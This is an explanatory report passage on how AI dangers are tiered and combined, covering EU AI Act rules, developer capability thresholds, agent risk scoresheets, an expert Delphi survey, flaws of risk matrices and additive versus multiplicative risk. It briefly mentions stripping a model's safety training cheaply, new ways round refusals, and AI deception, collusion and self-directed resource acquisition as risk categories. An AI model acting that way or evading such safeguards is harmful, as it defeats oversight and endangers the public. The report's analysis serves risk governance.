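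A system that profiles people cannot use the exception. Software that tidies the town's outage reports probably could, but software that switches power lines could not. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that puts their systems on a lower level. They note that the European Commission has not specified a method for calculating risk, which makes this easier.

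The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the armed drone from the hard cases has no level under it. If a police force adopted the drone's software, the Act would apply. The most lethal uses are missing from the EU's ranking because they fall outside the Act's scope, so their absence is not evidence that legislators considered them safe.

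The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, and that some systems already on the market get a grace period. The town's controller could therefore qualify as high-risk today, but its provider would not have to meet any of the duties until December 2027.

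### Capability thresholds

A general-purpose model can write letters or help design a virus, so AI developers judge how dangerous it is by testing what it can do rather than by listing its uses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as schemes in which capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards.

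The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model is rated *High* if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and *Critical* if it could introduce an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Lethality helps to set the thresholds, but the tests measure a model's abilities rather than expected deaths.

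The EU has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Toh and Jain note, the AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold measures effort, so a more efficient developer might reach the same abilities without crossing it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, has developers define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although developers may also include estimates of risk or the model's tendencies. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that developers decide in advance what they would do if a model reached it. Developers can use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit.

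The town's controller would probably get no tier under any of these schemes, because a program trained only to balance electricity is too small and specialised. If the supplier built it on a large general-purpose model, that model would have a tier. But the tier would be based on tests of subjects such as hacking and biology, so it would not show how often the model misjudges demand on a cold evening.

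*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sought a better basis for tiers. The paper acknowledges that capability tests are relatively simple to run. But these tests may miss abilities in a model with uneven strengths, and can establish only a lower bound on what it can do. They also don't account for the people who might use the model or the defences those people would face.

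Caputo and colleagues therefore prefer to base tiers on expected harm, stated as an X% chance of Y harm. For instance, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject those harms at 95% and 5%. The town's controller already has the necessary numbers, so officials would only have to assign those numbers to a tier. Where such estimates are too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario defining the top tier and partial versions defining the lower ones. They recommend capability thresholds only for risks that suit neither approach.

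They also recommend a safety buffer for measurement error. The controller's estimated yearly chance of failure is 1%. If that estimate could be off by 1.5 percentage points, the controller would go into a tier that began at 2%, because its true chance of failure could be as high as 2.5%. The buffer should be larger for higher tiers and shrink as measurement improves.

Systems should be classified before training, at points during training, before release, and after release if circumstances change. For example, a new way to get past a model's refusals could move an old model into a higher tier even if nobody had changed it. Once a system has a tier, companies could choose any safeguards that reduce the risk enough, or a regulator could require particular safeguards for each tier. The experts left that choice partly to politics, but agreed that the present division of responsibility between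 companies, governments and outside assessors was probably not the best.

These recommendations came from a meeting, and nobody has shown that assessors could estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic well enough to use them. Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks a more promising place to start, because existing incident reports provide a baseline and small attacks will probably come before large ones. Their proposal would at least let others challenge such estimates, which is harder when a capability threshold is set without specifying how much harm it represents.

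### Scored rubrics

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer a scoresheet for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. An assessor gives each agent 1, 2 or 3 points on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. The scoresheet averages the points and also keeps the highest single score. Liu and colleagues applied it to typical examples of seven kinds of agent:

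| Kind of agent | Total | Average | Dimensions scoring 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | 2 | High |
| Physical agent | 23 | 1.92 | 4 | High |
| Decision support | 17 | 1.42 | 1 | High |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |
| Coding autocomplete | 14 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |

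Physical agents, such as driverless cars and surgical robots, get the top score for autonomy, authority to act, blast radius and irreversibility. But their average is lower than that of software that calls outside tools, because they score only 1 on five other dimensions, including the number of routes by which data could leak. Averaging lets a low score on one danger offset a high score on an unrelated one, so a driverless car's low score for data leaks brings down its average without making it any safer for pedestrians.

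Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, so they put an agent in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at the highest of five autonomy levels. An agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension and averages below 1.5. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension averages exactly 1, and one that averages 1.5 or more must score at least 2 somewhere, which already makes it at least medium-risk. The average therefore never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues include it partly to separate low from medium.

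Relying on the highest score has a drawback too. Decision support, which includes tools advising doctors, enters the high tier solely because it may handle regulated data. It then faces the same kinds of controls as surgical robots, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find this too restrictive, but argue that catching high-risk properties early helps developers build safeguards. They also acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Their own scores for the seven kinds of agent are illustrative and don't measure actual products.

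The grid controller would probably belong in the high tier, because it runs in a continuous feedback loop and its failures affect the public. Connecting it to the water company's pumps could raise its score for "system reach" to 3, since the pumps belong to another organisation. That would increase its total score but could not raise its tier. A group of agents gets the highest tier of any member.

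Toh and Jain's MAIAM proposal ranks systems in order to decide who may use them. Tier 1 is for learning and open to everyone. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for vetted organisations, and nobody may publish a Tier 3 model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The assessor assigns a tier from 1 to 3 for capability, autonomy, domain, and usage and safety, then takes the highest:

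*T* = max(*T*capability, *T*autonomy, *T*domain, *T*usage and safety).

Autonomy can raise the tier of a system with modest ability. A system moves toward Tier 3 if it operates for long periods with authority over outside actions, or if it can acquire resources and change its own deployment. Using it in a high-consequence domain has a similar effect. A system that a supplier offers for operating critical infrastructure must be in Tier 3, so the town's controller belongs there even if its model is tiny. That seems right for an installed controller, but less so for the model alone, which a student might safely study on a laptop.

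Toh and Jain write that autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of a misuse or malfunction, but their formula doesn't multiply anything. It puts a system that reaches Tier 3 on autonomy alone in the same tier as one that reaches it on autonomy, capability and domain. Like ARC's rule, this prevents a low score from offsetting a high one, but it cannot show when several high-scoring factors make each other worse. Both schemes are proposals, and neither paper tests whether systems in the higher tiers cause more harm.

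### What counts as one system

The methods disagree about the town's controller partly because they assign levels to different things.

| Method | What receives the level | Result for the grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E* | A software function in a particular system | Index 1 if it acts alone, 3 if it only advises |
| IEC 61508 | A safety function | No level, but SIL 2 for the relay that guards it |
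| EU AI Act | A product or an intended use | High-risk if it is a safety component |
| Developers' frameworks | A model | Probably none |
| ARC | An agent as someone deploys it | High |
| MAIAM | A system, including its declared use | Tier 3 |

Ranking a model is efficient because one set of tests can inform thousands of later uses. But the result may not hold once someone changes the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a published model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. The original developer's tests would provide little information about the altered copy.

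Ranking a product works best when the product leaves the factory complete, like an insulin pump. Ranking a use covers many products with one rule, but gives a well-guarded controller and a poorly guarded one the same rank until someone examines them more closely. Assessing a deployment can account for the relay, the engineer on duty and the link to the pumps. This takes more work and goes out of date when any of these change, so Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment after each new integration.

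An assessor using any of these methods could easily miss the forecasting model that all three of the town's systems share. It is probably too small for a developer's framework to cover, and it has no use of its own that would put it on the EU's list. An assessor ranking the grid controller, the pumps or the taxis would see it only as one part of that system.

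## How far rankings of AI dangers can be trusted

Most AI systems are too new to rank by counting past accidents, so a ranking depends on experts' judgments and on a rule for turning those judgments into an order. Both can be flawed, even when everyone involved is careful and honest.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

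For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause between 2025 and 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, and MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology behind the study, publishes it in full. Two of the ten kinds are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
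| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

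Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity. These five came top in a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
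| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

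The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 would cause one. They note that a 10% chance over five years would count as intolerable under many risk frameworks.

The experts also considered a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Average severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Only five risks stayed above a 10% probability of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, and inequality and power centralisation were at 11% each. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The description of this scenario was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

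The category closest to the claim about combined systems is *multi-agent risks*, which includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures among interacting AI agents. It missed the top five, so its average severity was no higher than 3.44. With mitigations, its probability of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%. This is only weak evidence that combinations are less dangerous than the risks ranked above them. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". An expert with that view might count a cyberattack by cooperating agents under cyberattacks, leaving little to count under multi-agent risks.

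Other categories overlap too. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The list therefore mixes causes with effects. It also ranks kinds of risk rather than AI systems, so an official cannot use it to decide which tier a particular grid controller belongs in.

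The probabilities may be too high. The experts specialized in AI risk but didn't need a record of accurate forecasting to take part, and some had volunteered. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues reply that their figures are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a gap that large could separate a 20% chance from a 2% chance.

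Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated different risks. Environmental harm was rated by 34 experts and lack of transparency by 163. The order of the risks would still be correct if every expert exaggerated by the same amount, but it will be wrong if the people who study one danger are more alarmist than those who study another. The intervals in the table do not account for this. They show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, and even on that basis several overlap. The gap of 0.05 points between first and fifth place is too small to be strong evidence of their order.

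### How the question changes the order

The top five would have been different if Saeri and colleagues had ranked the risks by probability of catastrophe. Their list included false information, which had a probability of 12.8%, but left out AI misalignment (a system acting against the goals of its designers or users), which had a probability of about 17%.

The reason is how the average works. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it multiplies the number of each level by its probability and adds the results. For example, a risk with a 50% chance of level 2, a 40% chance of level 3 and a 10% chance of level 5 scores

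0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.7.

Averaging severity categories treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic harm. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe also scores 3, although the first might kill ten people and the second might kill two million. Srivastava avoids this problem by refusing to average the categories.

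The levels are very wide. Level 4 runs from about 100 deaths to a million, so the death tolls of two disasters in the same level can differ by a factor of 10,000. The scale also has to treat different kinds of harm as equivalent. Level 4 begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which equates one death with $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. Few people would defend that tenfold drop, and it makes a financial disaster easier to rate as catastrophic than a deadly one.

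Saeri and colleagues originally planned to start the catastrophic level at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss does not fit any level. The count of 18 risks also depends on this threshold, which could reasonably have been set elsewhere.

The experts also answered a simpler question about which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes trusting it in a medical emergency or depending on it emotionally, came 8th on this question but 20th by average severity.

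The difference may arise partly because every expert could vote on every risk, whereas only those with relevant knowledge rated its severity. Experts may also have sensible concerns that the severity scale left out, such as whether a harm can be reversed. One expert chose overreliance over risks that seemed highly probable but fixable, because they thought it would grow unnoticed, reinforce itself and be hard to reverse.

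An older ranking, reported in *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020), used different criteria again. At a two-day workshop, people from universities, the police, defence, government and business rated possible crimes by harm to victims, profit for the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The highest group consisted of fake audio and video, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Autonomous attack drones were in the middle group, and small robots that burgle houses were near the bottom.

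The workshop's ranking took profit into account, which favours fraud over murder. This makes sense for the police but less so for a ranking by lethality. The workshop also took place before chatbots were in wide use, so its list is mainly of historical interest. Fraud's absence from the top five in the Delphi study does not show that the danger from fraud has fallen, because the workshop considered only crimes, while the Delphi panel also considered accidents, unemployment and competition between states.

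### Errors built into risk matrices

Many organisations avoid averages by using a risk matrix, a table like the one in *MIL-STD-882E* that crosses levels of probability with levels of severity. Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). His argument works even with a table of four cells. Suppose a city rates the hazards from its software this way, and no failure can cost more than $100 million:

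| Yearly chance of failure | Loss under $50 million | Loss of $50 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Medium | High |
| Under 50% | Low | Medium |

The first problem is that very different risks can get the same rating. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and a 40% chance of losing $40 million is an expected loss of $16 million. Both are rated Low, although the second expected loss is 1,600 times the first.

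The matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Consider three pieces of city software:

| Software | Yearly chance of failure | Loss | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 35% | $40 million | $14 million | Low |
| Flood gates | 15% | $60 million | $9 million | Medium |
| Benefit payments | 60% | $15 million | $9 million | Medium |

An official who followed the ratings would leave the traffic signals until last, although they have the highest expected loss. Giving extra weight to large losses might justify putting the flood gates first, but it can't justify putting the payments software ahead of the traffic signals, because the payments software does less damage per failure and also has a lower expected loss.

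These reversals can be systematic. In each row above, the chance as a percentage and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 75, as in an example from Cox's paper. Among hazards that fit this pattern, every one rated Low has an expected loss above $12.5 million, and every one rated Medium has an expected loss of $12.5 million or less. The official would do better to toss a coin, which would be right half the time. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases. Such cases can arise when more likely failures cause smaller losses, which is common in software, where minor glitches happen far more often than disasters.

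The four-cell matrix is reliable only for comparing High with Low. Every High hazard has an expected loss of at least $25 million, and every Low hazard has less. Medium hazards can have expected losses from zero to nearly $50 million, so they overlap with both. If hazards are spread evenly across the cells, the chance that a random pair contains one High and one Low is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

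Adding more cells reduces the errors but cannot remove them. Cox proved that if every hazard in the top level is to be worse than every hazard in the bottom level, no top-level cell can share an edge with a bottom-level cell. Two hazards on either side of such an edge may be almost identical in one respect, while the lower-rated one is clearly worse in the other. A matrix with only two levels, such as "safe" and "dangerous", must have such an edge, so it will always rank some pairs in the wrong order.

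Assessors may also put the same risk in different cells when its outcome is uncertain. If a failure of the flood gates might cost from $1 million to $90 million, one assessor may choose the typical loss and another the worst case. The Delphi study handled this better than most matrices do because its experts could spread their points across several levels.

### Ranking dangers and spending a budget

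An official could not decide how to spend money from a ranking of dangers alone, even a perfect one, because the largest danger may be the hardest to reduce. In the Delphi study, experts estimated that mitigations would cut the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, although the probability for dangerous capabilities started about 5 points higher. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the mitigations would cost or which ones would work, and they caution that their priorities are not a cost-benefit analysis.

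Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009) that ranking possible repairs by how much risk each would remove, then funding them in that order until the money runs out, also fails when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Benefits are correlated when the repairs tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the imaginary town from earlier can afford two of three repairs, which all cost the same:

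| Repair | Loss avoided if it works | Chance that it works | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Pumps | $9 million | 50% | $4.5 million |
| Taxis | $8 million | 50% | $4 million |

The grid and pump repairs both rely on a corrected version of the same forecasting model, so either both work or neither does. The taxi repair replaces sensors, and its success has nothing to do with the other two. The town's choices are:

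| Pair funded | Expected loss avoided | Chance of avoiding no loss at all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and pumps | $9.5 million | 50% |
| Grid and taxis | $9 million | 25% |
| Pumps and taxis | $8.5 million | 25% |

Funding the top two repairs gives the town a 50% chance of getting nothing for its money. Funding the first and third instead halves that chance and reduces expected savings by only $500,000. Most towns would probably prefer this, for the same reason people buy insurance.

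A town that cared only about average savings would still choose the grid and pumps, unless their benefits overlapped. Suppose $6 million of the pump losses would come from power cuts that the grid repair would prevent anyway. If both repairs worked, they would save $13 million rather than $19 million. Their expected savings would then be $6.5 million, making the grid and taxis the better pair even on average.

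A more accurate score for the pump repair wouldn't fix this, because the repair's value depends on what else the town funds, and a score for a single item can't reflect that. Cox's remedy is to compare whole sets of repairs, much as an investor chooses a portfolio of shares. The town has only three pairs to compare. With 20 possible repairs and money for ten, there would be 184,756 sets, which a computer could easily compare if someone could supply the numbers.

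### The case for rough tiers

A portfolio calculation needs numbers that may not exist: how likely each repair is to work, how much it would save, and how strongly its success depends on the success of others. These dependencies must be estimated for each pair of repairs, and the number of pairs grows from three with three repairs to 4,950 with a hundred. Newly installed AI systems may have no recorded joint failures from which to estimate them. Methods that rank combinations of systems directly face much the same shortage of data.

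Without good data, an exact-looking number can be less trustworthy than a tier. A failure of the dam-gate system from the beginning would cost $2 billion. If engineers know only that its yearly chance of failure is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, its expected yearly loss is between $20,000 and $2 million. The parking system's expected loss of $500,000 falls inside that range, so engineers can't tell from the calculation which system should rank higher. They can still rank the dam-gate system with a rule that puts any system able to flood a town in the top tier.

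Simple tiers are also easy to apply and check. An inspector can see whether software controls a dam without a statistician, and a rival company or a journalist can check the inspector's answer. A detailed model may contain dozens of assumptions, and a company that wants a lower rating can adjust several of them slightly, with a plausible reason for each. Gasiola and colleagues' worry about "risk hacking" applies less to a short, fixed rule, although a company can still argue about what counts as controlling the dam.

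Cox's figures for random pairs may also make matrices look worse than they are in practice. Inspectors usually need to separate systems that could kill many people from systems that could not, rather than put two similar hazards in exact order. A well-designed matrix can do this because its highest and lowest ratings do not overlap. Cox recommended keeping matrices but using them cautiously and explaining the judgments behind them. He also observed that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, so there is little evidence from real organisations for either side.

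His result on budgets is a weaker objection to using rankings to assign legal duties than to using them to allocate spending. If the law requires every operator in the top tier to test its software, nobody has to choose between the grid and the pumps. But the regulator does have to choose if it has only enough inspectors to visit half of the operators.

Even when data are lacking, tiers can be faulted for hiding uncertainty. An assessor who doesn't know how often a system fails still has to guess its tier, and the label doesn't show that it was a guess. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the town's grid controller could be either Serious or High, depending on how the assessor interpreted the standard's terms for probability. Recording the estimated range next to the tier would take little effort and would let other people see how close the decision was. A regulator could then use the tiers to set minimum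 duties and the estimates, however rough, to decide which repairs or inspections to pay for.

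## Additive and multiplicative risk: what the words mean

A regulator who has an estimate for each AI system in a town may want one figure for the whole town. Whether to add or multiply the estimates depends on what they measure. The chance that at least one system fails, the chance that every system fails and the average yearly loss are each calculated differently.

A combined risk is *more than additive* if it exceeds the sum of the separate risks, each measured alone. It is *additive* if it equals that sum and *less than additive* if it falls short. A multiplicative risk is a product of stated factors, which can be larger or smaller than their sum. Multiplying 2 by 3 gives more than adding them, but multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 gives much less. Because probabilities never exceed 1, the product of two probabilities is never larger than their sum.

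### Adding and multiplying in the town

In the imaginary town, the grid controller, the pumping controller and the taxis each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, which would cost $10 million. Suppose they fail independently, meaning a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another.

The chance that at least one system fails is 1 minus the chance that none does:

1 − 0.99³ = 0.029701, or about 2.97%.

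This is slightly under the sum of 3%, because the sum counts a year with two failures twice. If the separate chances are correct for the town as it actually runs, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed their sum. It equals the sum only if no two systems ever fail in the same year.

The chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than the chance that a given system fails. Engineers rely on this reduction when they install backups. People who say that risks multiply, however, usually mean that the danger grows. Multiplying the losses doesn't express that either, because $10 million times $10 million is an amount in square dollars.

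The expected loss is $100,000 a year for each system and $300,000 for the town, which is exactly additive.

### Why expected losses add

Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses add even when the systems are not independent. Their result requires the total loss to be the sum of the component losses, in the same units and over the same period, with no loss counted twice. It also requires assessors to measure each component inside the connected system.

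To see why, take two systems and list every way that a year could turn out. Outcome *s* has probability *p*(*s*), and in that outcome the systems lose *L*₁(*s*) and *L*₂(*s*). The expected total loss is

Σ *p*(*s*) × [*L*₁(*s*) + *L*₂(*s*)] = Σ *p*(*s*)*L*₁(*s*) + Σ *p*(*s*)*L*₂(*s*).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from one system plus the expected loss from the other. We get it just by multiplying out the brackets, which works whether or not large losses from the two systems tend to fall in the same years. Mathematicians call this result *linearity of expectation*, and it holds for any number of systems.

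The town's figures confirm it. The table compares independent failures with the opposite extreme, in which the three systems always fail in the same year:

| Systems that fail | Total loss | Chance if independent | Chance if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 97.0299% | 99% |
| One | $10 million | 2.9403% | 0 |
| Two | $20 million | 0.0297% | 0 |
| Three | $30 million | 0.0001% | 1% |

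The average loss, found by multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results, is $300,000 a year in both cases. An insurer that covered the town would pay the same amount on average, but it would need much more cash in reserve if the systems failed together.

Suppose the town defines a catastrophe as a loss of $30 million or more. The three measures then give different answers about the same systems:

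| Measure | Sum of the systems, each alone | Combined, if independent | Combined, if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 3% | 2.97% | 1% |
| Expected yearly loss | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |

The chance of a catastrophe is more than additive even if the systems are independent, because no single system can lose $30 million. A more-than-additive result therefore does not by itself show that a connection is dangerous. Correlation, however, makes a catastrophe 10,000 times as likely. It also makes a year without any failure more likely, so a town that counted only those years might think that things had improved.

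### What breaks additivity

A connection can change the chance that a system fails. Suppose the prices that the grid controller sends to the pumps sometimes cause errors in the pumping software and raise its yearly chance of failure from 1% to 2%. The pumps' expected loss doubles to $200,000, and the town's total rises to $400,000. An assessor who tested the three systems separately would still report $300,000.

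Whether the risks add in this example depends on how assessors measure them. The expected losses add up to $400,000 if assessors measure them inside the connected town, as linearity requires. But the combined risk is more than additive by the definition above, which compares it with the systems measured alone. That comparison is the relevant one for judging a ranking of single systems. The connection could also make the combined risk less than additive. If the grid controller warned the pumps of coming outages and cut their chance of failure to 0.5%, the town's expected loss would fall to $250,000.

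Additivity can also break because failures do more damage together than they would separately. A hospital can cope without taxis, and perhaps without mains water for a day, but it may lose patients if it has no power or water and cannot move anyone out. Suppose that a failure of all three systems in the same year costs $1 billion instead of $30 million. Let *G*, *P* and *T* each equal 1 if the grid controller, the pumping controller or the taxis fail that year, and 0 if they don't. In millions of dollars,

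total loss = 10*G* + 10*P* + 10*T* + 970*GPT*.

The last part is an *interaction term*. It is a product, so it is zero unless all three systems fail, and then it adds the missing $970 million.

If the systems are independent, the interaction term adds $970 million × one in a million, or about $1,000 a year, so the possibility of a billion-dollar disaster raises the town's expected loss by about a third of 1%. If the systems always fail together, each still with a 1% chance of failure, the same term adds $9.7 million a year and raises the expected loss to $10 million, 33 times the original figure.

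Between these extremes, the interaction term would add as much as the three ordinary losses combined if all three systems failed together about once in 3,200 years. That is roughly 300 times as often as independence implies, but well within the range that a shared defect or a spreading failure could produce. An official assessing whether the interaction matters would therefore learn more from a rough estimate of the chance of joint failure than from a more precise estimate of the $1 billion.

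Interaction terms can also be negative. A shop closed by a blackout cannot lose the same day's sales again when the water supply fails. If $4 million of the pump losses overlap with the grid losses in this way, the formula needs a further term of −4*GP*. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for both kinds of interaction with a general formula in which the total loss can depend in any way on the disturbances, the links between them and people's responses. They are concerned that separate assessments can miss changed losses, shared causes, overlaps and safeguards that fail across several services, but they do not assume that the total will exceed the sum of the separate losses.

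### A test from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long debated whether the effects of two exposures add or multiply, and their standard example is asbestos and smoking. In 1979 Hammond and colleagues published a study of lung cancer among American insulation workers. A course page from VCU, a university in Virginia, gives the death rates, adjusted for age, per 100,000 man-years (one man-year is one man observed for one year):

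| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 58 |
| Smokers | 123 | 602 |

Asbestos alone adds 47 deaths to the background rate of 11, and smoking alone adds 112. If the effects were additive, men with both exposures would have a rate of 11 + 47 + 112, or 170. The actual rate was more than three times as high.

The multiplicative prediction is much closer. Asbestos alone multiplied the background rate by 5.2 and smoking alone by 10.9, so the predicted factor for the two together is about 57, and the observed factor was 53.

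VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain how to measure the departure from additivity when only ratios are available. The *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI, is

RERI = *RR*₁₁ − *RR*₁₀ − *RR*₀₁ + 1.

Each *RR* is a relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the group with neither exposure. *RR*₁₁ is for people with both exposures, and the other two are for people with only one. A RERI of zero means the effects are additive, a positive value means they are more than additive, and a negative value means they are less than additive. For the insulation workers, the RERI is 53.2 − 10.9 − 5.2 + 1, or about 38.

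To test for a multiplicative effect, epidemiologists instead divide *RR*₁₁ by the product of the other two relative risks. A result of 1 means the effects multiply exactly. Here the result is about 0.94, so the interaction in the same deaths is large and positive on the additive scale but slightly negative on the multiplicative scale.

This kind of disagreement is unavoidable. If one exposure multiplies a risk by *a* and the other by *b*, the additive prediction for both is *a* + *b* − 1 and the multiplicative prediction is *ab*. The gap between them is

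*ab* − (*a* + *b* − 1) = (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1),

which is zero only if one of the exposures has no effect. Whenever both matter, the data must depart from at least one of the predictions. As VanderWeele and Knol point out, reporting an interaction without naming the scale means only that both exposures have some effect.

### What the asbestos data can and cannot show

The insulation workers' rates do show that some deaths required both exposures. If every exposed smoker who died of lung cancer would also have died after only one of the exposures, the joint rate could not exceed the sum of the two single-exposure rates, 58 + 123 = 181. The same limit applies to the chance of at least one failure in the town. The joint rate was 602, so if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 421 deaths per 100,000 man-years required both exposures.

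We cannot tell from the rates how the exposures worked together. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide for researchers, says that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. Laboratory work has suggested some mechanisms. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes asbestos fibres carrying chemicals from smoke into lung cells, and smoke making it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres.

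The review also divides the 53-fold risk into 1 for the background, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction, but warns that biologists cannot really separate the shares. In practice, removing either exposure removes the whole interaction. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* notes that reducing smoking or asbestos exposure also reduces the cancer risk attributable to the other.

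Other studies have found weaker interactions. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* combines 17 studies. In those that followed groups of people over time, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 2.72, smoking alone by 6.42 and both together by 8.90. The additive prediction was 8.14 and the multiplicative one about 17.5, so the combined effect was only slightly more than additive. By contrast, *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* (Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2017) used data on 16,901 patients from 14 studies and found that the effects in men were consistent with a multiplicative interaction.

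Another review, *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, includes some studies, one of them of Quebec miners, that found no interaction on either scale. If both exposures cause cancer, there must be an interaction on at least one scale, so these studies were probably too small to detect it. Even in the textbook case, the size of the interaction varies with the workers studied, and perhaps with how much asbestos they breathed.

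### Choosing a scale

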